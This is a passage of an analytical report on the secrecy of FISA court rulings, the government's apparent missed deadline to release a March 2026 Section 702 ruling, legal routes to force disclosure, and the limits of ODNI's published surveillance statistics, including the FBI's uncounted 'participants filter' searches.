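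According to ODNI's statement, an amicus argued about the technique before the court, and the government changed its rules in response to the questions this raised. The court also considered whether the NSA would obtain the information from or with the help of a communications company, as Section 702 requires. So the public knows one of the legal questions and that the government won. It can't tell whether the court applied the statute's words in their ordinary sense or stretched them to cover the technique, which is the main thing Goitein would want to know.

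ODNI released a second ruling on the same day, from September 2021, about a technique that the FBI wanted to use for physical searches of foreign targets. The court asked the government and the amici to address four questions:

- whether the technique was a physical search under FISA, and in particular whether the people affected could reasonably expect privacy
- whether there was probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent owned, used or possessed the property, or was about to
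- whether the warrants were specific enough for the Fourth Amendment
- whether they met FISA's separate requirement to specify the nature and location of each property

The court approved the searches after limiting what the FBI could acquire, and ordered it to destroy data about people who were not targets. These restrictions help show what worried the judges, but ODNI redacted the technique, so a reader can't apply the ruling or tell what kind of search is now lawful. The January 2025 ruling has the same gap. The court refused the FBI's application because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each "facility" the FBI wanted to monitor, but what the bureau had proposed to do is still secret.

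ODNI says it can release the legal analysis and keep the sensitive facts secret. This works well when the court is judging written rules, as in the drug trafficking case, where a reader can follow the objection without knowing any of the targets. But when the court must decide whether a particular technique fits the words of a statute, the approach works badly because the answer depends on the facts ODNI has removed.

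Two further rulings show why this matters for legislation. In 2022 the FISA court held that a company's service did not make it an "electronic communications service provider", the kind of business that must assist with Section 702 surveillance, and in 2023 the Court of Review agreed. Congress widened the definition in 2024 to reverse the effect. Opponents warned that the government could now force small businesses of all kinds to help with surveillance. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department later assured the oversight board that it was applying the new definition only to services that the ruling had excluded. EPIC's list shows both rulings with the company's name, the docket number, and the day and month redacted. Without knowing which service the judges excluded, readers can't tell how much wider the definition needed to be or check the department's assurance.

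### How many rulings are missing?

ODNI posts the rulings it releases on a public website, and groups such as EPIC keep their own lists. Outsiders can count the published rulings but have no total to compare them with, because Section 1872 does not require ODNI to say how many rulings it has reviewed, how many it considered insignificant, or how many are still waiting. The Attorney General must make a summary public when a waiver is used, but the public is not told when officials decide that a ruling is not significant. Gaps in the docket numbers might have helped outsiders identify unpublished rulings, but the government redacts many of those numbers.

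According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in 2021 the FISA court granted 318 applications without changes, modified the orders sought in another 113, denied 20 in part, and denied 4 in full. These figures give a rough idea of the court's workload, but they don't show how many of the decisions interpreted the law. A judge may deny an application simply because the evidence is weak, or may approve one based on an entirely new reading of a statute.

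Appointments of amici are a better clue, because the court is supposed to appoint them when a legal question is novel or significant. EPIC counts 29 occasions between the 2015 law and the end of 2023, but that isn't the number of rulings ODNI should have published. Judges may skip an appointment they think inappropriate, so the count leaves out any important ruling in a case without an amicus. They may also appoint one in a case that doesn't meet the test.

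The congressional committees can compare the classified rulings they receive with the ones that ODNI publishes, so they should notice if a ruling they have read is never published. They are less likely to catch a ruling that officials have wrongly treated as routine. The Justice Department decides which rulings to send them using a test of significance similar to the one for publication, so a ruling that fails one test will probably fail the other. The judges know about every ruling and could publish an opinion themselves, as they have done before. The public index that Goitein proposes would show everyone else how many rulings remain unpublished without revealing their contents.

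## What happens when the government misses a declassification deadline?

The FISA court issued an important ruling on March 17, 2026, when it approved another year of Section 702 surveillance. Outsiders usually can't tell when such a ruling hasn't been released, but they knew about this one because a newspaper reported on it within weeks and senators who had read it kept mentioning it in public. As far as news coverage shows, by the start of December the government had not released the ruling, no judge had ordered its release, and Congress had not renewed Section 702.

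### What is known about the ruling

Everything the public knows about the ruling comes from press reports and legislators. According to The American Prospect (2026), the *New York Times* reported on April 9 that the judge had objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process raw messages. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the FBI's version of these filters as a dropdown menu that let agents narrow the results of a query to particular participants, some of whom might be Americans. Officials did not originally count this filtering as a separate query.

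The court disagreed, according to the *Times* report relayed by IBTimes UK. It found that narrowing the results to one American's messages counted as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. WIRED reports that analysts could use the filters without the approval, justification and record that the 2024 law requires for such searches. The published counts of queries could also omit uses of the filters.

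It is hard to judge how serious this was. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department had concluded by early April that filtering should count as a query, and the FBI was recording and restricting it accordingly. It is unclear from that account whether the other agencies had done the same or whether the court thought the change was enough. The *Times* later reported that the department was appealing, which suggests it does not accept the whole decision. The result of any appeal is not public.

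Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the ruling, told colleagues in a letter on April 13 that the court had "found major compliance problems" (Wyden, 2026), and by June he was writing of "serious abuses". He wants Congress to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages, so he has a reason to stress the worst parts. Secrecy has also caused confusion: some reporters assumed that Wyden's separate warning about a secret legal interpretation referred to the March ruling, but sources told Mother Jones that he meant a different classified opinion (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026).

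### A request from the committee's leaders

Congress had to decide in April whether to renew Section 702, but it postponed the decision with short extensions. On April 30 Wyden proposed an extension that would also have forced the ruling's release before the next vote. He told the Senate that the law already required declassification and that his bill only required it "now", according to the floor record on Congress.wiki (2026).

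Congress chose a 45-day extension instead. Wyden had wanted a shorter one but won a concession, The Intercept (2026) reports. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed to write to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General. Senator Wyden's office published the text of their letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Cotton and Warner wrote that the two offices were "currently conducting a declassification review" and that they expected publication within 15 days, in time to inform the Senate's debate.

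On May 1, two senators from different parties, who lead the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, sent a letter asking for the release of a document that the law already required officials to publish. The senators had no power to order the release, and May 15 passed without one.

On June 3, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that he had left a classified letter about the ruling's findings in the Senate's secure reading facility, where senators and their cleared staff could read it. Senators who read it could learn what the court had found before they voted, but they couldn't explain it to voters afterwards.

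Section 702 lapsed on June 12, a day after the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218. The ruling doesn't seem to have been the main reason. IBTimes UK reports that Democrats refused to extend the law while Bill Pulte was acting Director of National Intelligence. Wyden said in *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026) that he had asked for five more weeks along with a few transparency measures, and that Cotton had blocked him.

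The surveillance carried on anyway. The law lets collection continue until the court's yearly approval runs out, even if Congress lets the law lapse first. The approval in this case is the March 17 ruling, which the public can't read. EPIC calls it "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive".

### Did the government miss a legal deadline?

In July, Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that he expected the FISA Court ruling to come out "in advance of the statutory deadline". The deadline was September 13, 180 days after the ruling. Eleven days after that date, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had missed it. Officials had released the previous year's approval after 178 days.

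On October 26 Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and to Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in late July. They demanded the ruling and, by November 6, an explanation that named the officials responsible for the delay. The White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not respond to WIRED's questions.

September 13 was the legal deadline according to the administration's own documentation, which counts from the ruling. But *Title 50* of the U.S. Code counts from the start of the review, and ODNI has not said when this review began, so the deadline may have been a different date.

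The best public evidence is the letter from Cotton and Warner. If the review was already under way on May 1, as they wrote, the 180 days ended no later than October 28. Officials could reply that senators don't run the review and may have been mistaken. But Blanche's answer also suggests that the 180 days had begun, because otherwise he could hardly have expected to finish before the deadline. A review that began in July would be due between late December and late January. The government was therefore late by its own documentation and very probably late under the statute when EPIC sued in November, but an outsider can't prove that it had missed the statutory deadline.

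The statute makes no exception for a ruling that is under appeal. If the director had used the national security waiver, there should be a public summary, but nobody has reported one. Officials could also have claimed that the ruling contained no significant interpretation of law, though Blanche's promise makes that claim awkward.

Wyden and Schiff suspect that the administration wants Congress to renew Section 702 before anyone can read the ruling. Officials have cited the FBI's good record in arguing for renewal. A fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling put the bureau's compliance at 98.9 percent, and WIRED found that none of seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing that the bureau's queries were over 99 percent compliant "per the FISA Court itself". *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*,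 a Jake Laperruque essay reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, criticizes that remark. The delay may have a more innocent cause, such as turnover at ODNI, which three people ran between May and August, or lawyers wanting to finish an appeal first. But the administration hasn't publicly offered either explanation, and the statute doesn't require one.

### Can a FOIA suit enforce the duty?

EPIC asked ODNI for the ruling under FOIA on October 7. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ODNI agreed on October 15 to expedite the request. EPIC asked for an update on October 30 and November 16 but heard nothing. On November 24 it sued in the federal district court in Washington, asking a judge to order the release of this one document.

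FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide on a request, so EPIC can challenge ODNI's failure to respond regardless of how the judge interprets section 1872. It is less clear whether the missed declassification deadline helps EPIC's case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a similar argument in a case against the Justice Department.

In March 2016, EFF requested all the court's significant opinions, and it sued that April. It wanted the older rulings in particular, because the government had released none from before June 2015 under the new law. By 2018 the two sides were arguing over six opinions the government had withheld in full.

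The Department of Justice's *Defendant’s Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2018) said that Congress had given private parties no right to sue over the declassification duty, and that EFF could not get around this by suing under FOIA. It relied on two appeals court decisions in which requesters had used FOIA to seek records of President Kennedy's assassination that a special disclosure law also covered. The courts refused to apply that law's standards, which one court said would mean "judicially hybridizing the two acts". The department added that FOIA reaches only existing documents, so a judge could not use it to make officials write the summary that a waiver requires.

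EFF's *Plaintiff’s Reply in Support of Cross Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2018) conceded that nobody could sue directly to enforce the duty, but asked the judge to interpret it when deciding whether the government had justified its secrecy. Judges in FOIA cases already interpret tax law when the tax authorities withhold records, and the executive order on classification when an agency withholds secrets. EFF objected that the government wanted to let agencies cite other laws as grounds for withholding a record but not let requesters cite them as grounds for release. An agency in a FOIA case must give the court an index describing each document it withholds, and EFF argued that the government could have put the missing summaries there.

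EFF's comparison with the classification order seems logically right to me. If a judge may ask whether officials followed the president's rules for keeping a document secret, it's odd for the judge to ignore Congress's rules about the same document. But winning the point might not have changed much, because the declassification duty allows officials to withhold an opinion in full, and judges rarely reject the executive's predictions of harm.

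The two sides also disagreed about whether the duty covers rulings from before 2015. The government said Congress had not intended the law to apply retroactively. EFF replied that the law covers "each" significant opinion and that reviewing a document that is still classified is not retroactive. A federal court in Washington had already taken the government's view in 2017, in a case brought by EPIC, and EFF asked the California judge not to follow that decision. The California judge appears to have sided with the government in 2019. No court is known to have used a FOIA case to enforce section 1872.

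EPIC's new case avoids the dispute about old rulings, since the court issued this one eleven years after the law passed. The government can still argue that enforcing the deadline is not a FOIA judge's role. But EPIC may be able to get part of the ruling without relying on the deadline. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a document that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and ODNI would struggle to claim that this ruling has no such parts because it published a redacted version of the equivalent ruling a year earlier.

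The bigger problem is time, because a FOIA suit that takes years gives officials little reason to meet a 180-day deadline, even if it succeeds. On March 18, 2026, the day after the secret ruling, Judge James Boasberg ordered the Justice Department to turn over records of Section 702 violations to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The FBI had until April 10 to process 28 pages, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which calls its lawsuit "long-running".

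A plaintiff could instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. This seems better suited to a missed deadline, but the plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury that a court could remedy, and might have to prove when a secret review began.

### Does the First Amendment give the public a right to read the rulings?

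The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend criminal trials, and lower courts have extended this right to many court documents. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has argued for years that the right should also cover the FISA court's legal opinions. A constitutional right would have a clear advantage over section 1872, because judges would decide what had to stay secret and Congress could not repeal the right.

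The FISA court rejected an early version of the argument in 2007. Judge John Bates did acknowledge that the court had issued several "legally significant decisions that remain classified", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*. In 2016 the ACLU tried again, asking for the significant opinions issued between the September 11, 2001, attacks and the passage of the USA FREEDOM Act. The government says the 2015 duty doesn't cover most of these rulings.

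That request became *ACLU v. United States*. In 2020 the FISA court held that it had no jurisdiction over the request, and the Court of Review held that it had none over the appeal. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, writing that the Court should have heard a dispute about public access to judicial proceedings that had such wide consequences.

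These decisions left people who claim a constitutional right to read the opinions without an obvious court to hear their claims, and none settled whether the public has that right. The FISA court's judges can still publish an opinion on their own initiative, so the judge who wrote the March ruling may be better able to get it released than any outside plaintiff.

### Can Congress refuse to renew the program?

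Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gives lawmakers leverage. The executive might have to release the ruling to get a renewal. In October, a coalition of 23 civil liberties groups urged congressional leaders to reject any renewal while the ruling stayed secret.

A threat to delay renewal can achieve little, as it did in the spring of 2026. The threat led to a letter from Cotton and Warner, but Congress granted the 45-day extension before anyone had released anything. Congress could have made the extension conditional on publication, as Wyden proposed.

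When the law did lapse, the consequences were mild. WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies still have to hand over messages while the court's approval lasts, and risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse. Elizabeth Goitein told the station that the FISA court has 30 days to resolve a company's challenge and would probably enforce compliance quickly. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites a report in The Intercept that Clayton testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

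The more important date is March 17, 2027, when the court's approval runs out. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Blanche, Clayton and CIA Director John Ratcliffe told Congress in a joint letter that the President had asked them to seek a renewal now, before Democrats take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to renew the law this year. Warner thinks the only way to do that is to attach it to a larger bill.

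Putting the renewal in the annual defense bill would weaken the leverage further, because a lawmaker who wanted to hold out for the ruling would also have to vote against the defense budget. More than two dozen groups objected in November to putting it in that bill or any other bill that Congress has to pass, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

Even without such a bill, threatening to let Section 702 lapse is a crude way to get a ruling released. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. A member of Congress who believes this is unlikely to give it up to obtain one document, and officials know that. The threat is most credible from members who already doubt the program, but most of them want a warrant requirement even more than they want the ruling.

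Congress has more direct powers that it hasn't used here. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information, and if the President objects, the full Senate can decide. A single member could also read the ruling aloud on the floor, since the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But a member who read the ruling aloud could lose a committee seat and future access to secrets, and colleagues might reasonably object to one person deciding what is safe to publish.

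### The Kennedy assassination records

Congress passed the JFK Records Act in 1992 to open the government's files on the assassination of President Kennedy. The Act presumed that records should be released immediately, and an agency needed clear and convincing evidence of harm to postpone a release.

The Assassination Records Review Board, an independent panel of five private citizens, judged that evidence. It could read the withheld text and overrule the agency, which could then appeal only to the President. The board worked from 1994 to 1998 and opened a great many records. Today's Public Interest Declassification Board cannot overrule agencies in this way.

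The Act required the release of everything else by October 26, 2017, unless the President certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. By then the board had been closed for nineteen years. President Trump allowed agencies to withhold some records in 2017 and again in 2018. President Biden postponed releases in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 he approved agency plans for the remaining records. Trump ordered a full release in January 2025, and the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages that March. In the rush, officials published the Social Security numbers of living people.

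A deadline set 25 years in advance therefore slipped by more than seven years. But each president had to sign a public decision to postpone, and the early decisions set a new date. Anyone could see that the government was withholding records and who was responsible. By contrast, keeping the March 2026 ruling secret has not required anyone to sign anything.

### The COVID-19 Origin Act

The COVID-19 Origin Act became law on March 20, 2023, with no votes against it in either chamber. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify all information about possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic's origin, and to send Congress an unclassified report. The act called for specific details, including the names, roles and symptoms of any researchers at the institute who fell ill in autumn 2019. The director could redact only what was necessary to protect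 sources and methods.

ODNI published a short report on June 23, five days late. Without naming them, ODNI said that several of the institute's researchers had been ill that autumn, with some symptoms consistent with COVID-19 but not enough to establish it. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the law's sponsors, said that the administration had not complied, because the law called for the underlying information and ODNI had mostly supplied its own summary. Other Republicans welcomed the report as a useful first step.

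When Biden signed the law, he said he would declassify as much as possible, consistent with his constitutional authority to protect national security, which left him room to withhold more than the text allowed. Because Congress had asked for the names in public, readers can see that they are missing, but not whether publishing them would have exposed a source or officials simply preferred to write a summary.

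### What made compliance likelier

| | FISA court rulings (section 1872) | JFK Records Act | COVID-19 Origin Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | When the review begins | When the law passed | When the law passed |
| Time allowed | 180 days | 25 years for the last records | 90 days |
| Outsiders who could overrule an agency | None | Review board, until 1998 | None |
| How officials could withhold | Redaction, or a waiver with a public summary | Board approval, later a presidential certification | Redaction for sources and methods |
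| Result | Two rulings released within days of the limit in 2025, the March 2026 ruling still secret | Most records public early, the rest years late | Report five days late, without required details |

A deadline with no penalty can still work when officials are willing to meet it. ODNI met the 180-day limit in 2025 but appears to have broken the same statute in 2026, probably because publishing had become a greater political risk. The 2026 ruling was due during a fight over renewal, and the officials deciding on its release wanted Congress to vote their way.

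A publicly known start date stops officials from arguing about whether they are late. For a law that applies to a single subject, making the date public doesn't reduce secrecy. For court rulings, the period would start on the day the court rules, as it already does in the administration's documentation.

The review board probably did more for disclosure than any of the deadlines. It could read what the agencies wanted to hide, it had no program of its own to protect, and the agencies had to persuade it to keep a record secret. The Kennedy files were about thirty years old when the board opened them, and a current surveillance ruling is more sensitive, so the comparison has limits. But the long postponements all came after the board had closed and the decision had returned to the president and the agencies.

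Specific demands and signed postponements make a missed deadline easier to see, and critics used both to embarrass the government, but neither forced it to publish on time. An expiry date could force timely publication if the program stopped on that date and Congress refused to extend it without the document. Section 702 has lapsed, but officials have so far gained nine more months of surveillance under a ruling they haven't released.

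## What do statistics about secret surveillance show and leave out?

The government published its yearly surveillance statistics on time on April 1, 2026, but the FISA court's ruling from two weeks earlier is still secret. Totals are easier to release than legal opinions because a national total rarely reveals a target or a method. But readers have to take more on trust, since a total doesn't show how it was calculated.

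### Who must count what

Section 1873 of Title 50 in the U.S. Code divides the counting among three offices. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports how many of the government's applications the FISA court granted, modified and denied, and how often it appointed an amicus. The Director of National Intelligence reports how the agencies used their powers. For Section 702, that means the number of court orders and good-faith estimates of:

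- the number of targets
- the search terms about known Americans that agencies used to retrieve the contents of messages
- the queries about known Americans that retrieved only metadata, such as who contacted whom
- the ordinary criminal investigations of Americans that the FBI opened because of the data

Both reports are due every April. The director's report also covers individual wiretaps, business records and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records.

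The 2015 law exempted the third office, the FBI, from counting its queries, although these have caused the most trouble in Congress. ODNI voluntarily published FBI totals starting with those for 2021, and Congress ended the exemption from January 2025. The FBI must now also count queries made only to find evidence of a crime and queries about Americans it is investigating or trying to protect.

The remaining exemptions are narrower. The director reports some estimates below 500 only as "fewer than 500". If some agencies can't count their metadata queries, the director may publish a partial count but must also say publicly when a full count is likely to be available. The FBI's yearly report on disciplining staff for improper searches goes only to Congress.

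The law makes the courts' report and the FBI's counts subject to declassification review, but not the counts from the director of national intelligence. Congress decided in advance that those counts were safe to publish, as it did with the intelligence budget. Officials still treat the counts as secret until the director declassifies them. ODNI (2026) announced that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had declassified the statistics for release.

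### The figures for 2025

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The number has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except in 2020.

A target is a foreign person, group or organization whose email address, phone number or other identifier the government has chosen for collection. If analysts don't know that two addresses belong to the same person, they count two targets, so the total probably overstates how many people the government targets. The total also leaves out people who write to targets, including Americans, even though the agencies collect their messages too.

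The best-known series covers the FBI's searches for Americans. Each FBI reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | FBI total | What the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | Every query, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Unique search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Unique search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Unique search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Unique search terms |

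The figure of 7,413 counts distinct search terms, so it is neither the number of searches nor the number of Americans involved. If agents search for one email address a hundred times, the current method counts it once. If they search for one person's name, passport number and three email addresses, it counts five. The "person" may also be a company.

Other agencies count searches differently. When the NSA searches the contents of messages, it counts the terms its lawyers approved, whether or not anyone used them, while the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center count the terms their staff used. Together the three agencies reported 7,724 terms in 2025. For metadata, the NSA counts every query, including repeats. Adding these numbers would give a total with no clear meaning.

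The new FBI counts are more informative. In 2025, 3,934 of the bureau's search terms concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for. Agents began recording these purposes only in January, so the counts omit the first month of the reporting year.

From 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans because of Section 702 data, but this count excludes anyone whom the FBI considers a threat to national security. The bureau generally receives Section 702 data only on targets relevant to its national security investigations, so the count leaves out the cases where it is most likely to use the data against an American.

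### How much of the fall after 2021 was real?

The FBI removed repeated queries from its count for 2022, the same year the table shows a 96 percent drop in its searches, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the bureau searched that much less. In 2021 it had counted every query, while the CIA, for example, counted unique terms for its content searches. According to *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), a law firm's newsletter article, this difference could lead to "dramatically different" results.

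ODNI's report for that year gave the total as about 204,000 by the old counting method and 119,383 by the new one. The change in method therefore accounts for about 85,000 queries, less than 3 percent of the overall drop of 3.3 million. By the old method, the total still fell by 94 percent.

*Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, says the FBI ran 3,171,012 queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second. According to a footnote, almost all of the first-half queries came from several large batches run by one user, who was looking for potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. The drop therefore doesn't mean agents had become far more careful.

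A batch job runs many queries at once under a common justification. If any term in it relates to an American, the FBI's systems count every query in the batch as a search for an American. A batch with one query about an American and 49 about foreigners adds 50 to the total. Some of the 3.2 million searches may therefore not have been about Americans.

PCLOB reports in its main text that queries dropped by 93 percent after the FBI changed a default setting in summer 2021. Searches had included Section 702 data unless agents opted out, and after the change, they had to opt in. But if the one user's batches made up at least 93 percent of the first-half total, the FBI's other queries did not fall at all between the two halves. The published figures can't show what effect the new setting had.

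A better starting point is the second half of 2021, when the FBI was running queries at a rate of about 446,000 a year. The 2022 total, counted by the old method, was 204,000, a drop of a little over half. This estimate is rough because those six months may not have been typical and came after some of the reforms. But it is probably closer to the actual change in the FBI's habits that year than 94 or 96 percent.

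ODNI's 2025 report discloses the change in method only deep in the text, while its summary says that "the methodology for counting does not change".

### Why the later totals are hard to interpret

The FBI has counted its searches by the same basic method since 2022, and the total fell by about half in 2023 and by 90 percent in 2024. In April 2024 the FISA court wrote that the "striking" decline was enough to show that the bureau's searches had become less intrusive overall.

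According to PCLOB, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why the numbers fell. The department suggested that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline were part of the reason, and it had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through the data manually instead of searching it. An agent who does this may see more of Americans' messages than a search would have returned, but the total doesn't include manual reading.

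The total number of FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose by 34 percent in 2025. ODNI says that it "increased slightly", while PCLOB's summary compares 2025 with 2023 and reports an 87 percent decline. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) emphasizes the increase, but wrongly describes the two yearly totals as figures for December 2024 and November 2025. The Record notes that the FBI's letter to Congress about the increase didn't explain it.

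Section 1873 doesn't require a count of the FBI's "sensitive" searches, but PCLOB also published one. These searches, such as those for politicians, journalists or religious organizations, are subject to stricter FBI rules. They rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, much faster than the overall total. There may be a good explanation, such as foreign hackers targeting members of Congress, but readers who saw only the overall total wouldn't know that sensitive searches had risen so sharply.

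### Searches that nobody counted

Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had included a dropdown menu for narrowing search results, known as the "participants filter". An agent could, for instance, search for a foreign suspect and then pick an American from a list of people who had been in contact with him. The FBI didn't count this second step as a new query, so its system didn't record it and the published total didn't include it.

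According to PCLOB, Justice Department staff noticed the filter in August 2024 while reviewing an FBI field office. In February 2025 the department concluded that each use of it counted as a new query, and the FBI switched it off that month. The FBI later restored a version that logs each use and applies the normal rules.

Nobody can now count the earlier uses, so every total in the table is incomplete. That includes the 2025 total, because its reporting year began in December 2024, before the FBI switched off the filter. The repair may also have raised the 2025 total by adding searches that the FBI previously ignored, so some of the reported increase could come from better counting. ODNI's report doesn't mention the filter.

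The gap also matters for the 2024 decline. In April 2024 Congress made official queries more burdensome, but agents could still unofficially find an American's messages by filtering existing results. There's no evidence that they switched to the filter on purpose, but the FBI kept no records that would show it if they had.

PCLOB thinks the risk to privacy was probably minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the original search had returned and that the agent could already read. The Justice Department thought that most filter searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard if the original search did. It found no sign that anyone had used the filter for an improper search.

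These points are reasonable but not decisive. Every query retrieves a subset of messages that the government already holds, and Congress regulates queries because picking out one American's messages is itself intrusive. The lack of evidence of misuse is also weak reassurance when the system didn't record the searches.

Another reason for caution is that no quorum of the board voted on the findings. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, but it had only one when its staff published the report. In Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), an ACLU lawyer objects that the board was meant to be independent and to have several members, and now meets neither condition. Even so, the staff published the details that critics need to challenge the FBI's totals.

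The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) goes further, arguing that the 2025 totals for the FBI, NSA and CIA are all incomplete. The center is a legal policy institute that favors a warrant requirement. Its argument relies on press reports that the secret March 2026 ruling concerned other filtering tools at these agencies. The paper also says that the FBI's tool appeared to have the Justice Department's approval.

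The center's claim about 2024 is well supported, because PCLOB confirms that uses of the participants filter can't be counted. For 2025, the gap before February follows from the government's own account. The larger claim about the other tools is plausible but can't be checked until the ruling is public. It also depends on whether the court or the agencies are right about what counts as a query, since the totals are too low under the court's definition but may be nearly complete under the agencies' definition.

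### The estimate that has never been published

The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' communications it collects under Section 702, and section 1873 doesn't require one. So voters know roughly how many foreigners the government targets, but not how much of the resulting loss of privacy falls on Americans.

Senator Wyden and others have asked since 2011 for an estimate of how many Americans' communications are collected under surveillance aimed at foreigners. In 2012 the NSA's inspector general replied that producing one would violate Americans' privacy and was beyond his office's capacity. ODNI later told members of the House that it would try, but in 2017 Dan Coats, then the director, said it wasn't feasible. An email address usually doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. Coats said analysts would have to investigate people who were not targets to find out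 whether they were Americans, and that the work would take them away from real threats.

The privacy objection is serious for an exact count, but a sample would require investigating far fewer people. In 2011 the NSA reviewed about 50,000 items by hand so that the FISA court could estimate how many purely domestic messages one type of collection was picking up. That was easier to estimate because it depended on people's locations rather than their nationality. Still, the number of messages with at least one end in the United States would be a useful substitute for a count based on nationality, if officials published the method and the margin of error.

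The existing figures measure something much smaller. According to ODNI, the NSA issued 4,043 intelligence reports in 2025 that drew on Section 702 and referred to an American. That count covers only information an analyst judged worth reporting, and some of the references may have come from other surveillance. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 50, §1881a*, agency heads must also count the targets they later find to be inside the United States, but ODNI's report doesn't include that number.

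### What the numbers are good for

The statistics are most useful for showing large changes over several years when the definition stays the same. For example, the number of targets rose 30 percent in two years. Analysts may count some people twice, but that error would have to grow a lot to explain the rise. Changes from one year to the next deserve less attention, because one event can dominate a total. The number of American identities that the NSA revealed to other agencies on request nearly doubled in 2025, to 24,487, and ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers.

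An unusual statistic can also give Congress a reason to ask questions. The FBI's searches solely for evidence of a crime rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, even though Congress had banned most such searches. All 1,081 fell under an exception for finding material that the government must preserve or disclose in court cases, such as evidence that could help a defendant. A committee with access to classified records can check whether the exception applied.

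Justice Department staff found the filter problem by looking at how agents worked, not from the published numbers. The public could read about it after ODNI released the court's March 2025 ruling that September. The accuracy of a published number depends on its definition and the audit behind it, and here both missed the same searches. The Justice Department now audits every search for an American that the FBI identifies, but not those the FBI fails to identify. The 98.9 percent compliance rate that officials cited in March 2026, for example in the fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), leaves out those searches too. As Goitein (2026) told Congress in January, the number of violations among the untracked searches remains unknown.

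It would help if officials recalculated earlier totals whenever a definition changed. ODNI did this for 2022, so outsiders can separate the effect of the new method from the fall in searches. ODNI can't do the same for the participants filter because the FBI didn't keep the records.

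## Do public reports on secret programs keep their bad news?

Readers couldn't tell from the FBI's published totals why its searches had fallen. They needed the written report by the privacy board's staff. Congress asks for written reports on many secret programs, usually with a version that the public could read. Officials can shape that version by choosing which facts to leave out. Five examples, four American and one British, give some idea of how often unfavorable findings stay in.

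### The classified annex clause

Congress normally asks for a report "in unclassified form" that "may include a classified annex". Without an annex, an agency would have to classify the whole report or give Congress very little detail.

The clause doesn't specify which facts belong in the annex, so the ordinary classification rules apply. A classified figure goes into the annex unless an official with authority over it agrees to declassify it. The author chooses the wording and emphasis of the public text, but the agency that classified the facts controls which ones the author can use there. Although the author often works for that agency, an inspector general may have to write about an army's failures using figures that the army's allies can classify.

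A reporting law's wording can also let officials classify a whole report. Under a 2019 law reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Pentagon's yearly assessment of missile defenses "may be submitted in unclassified form, and may include a classified annex". Because the phrase is "may be submitted" instead of the usual "shall be submitted", officials can classify the entire assessment without breaking that law. The usual wording requires an unclassified report but sets no minimum for how much it must contain.

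### Weapons tests

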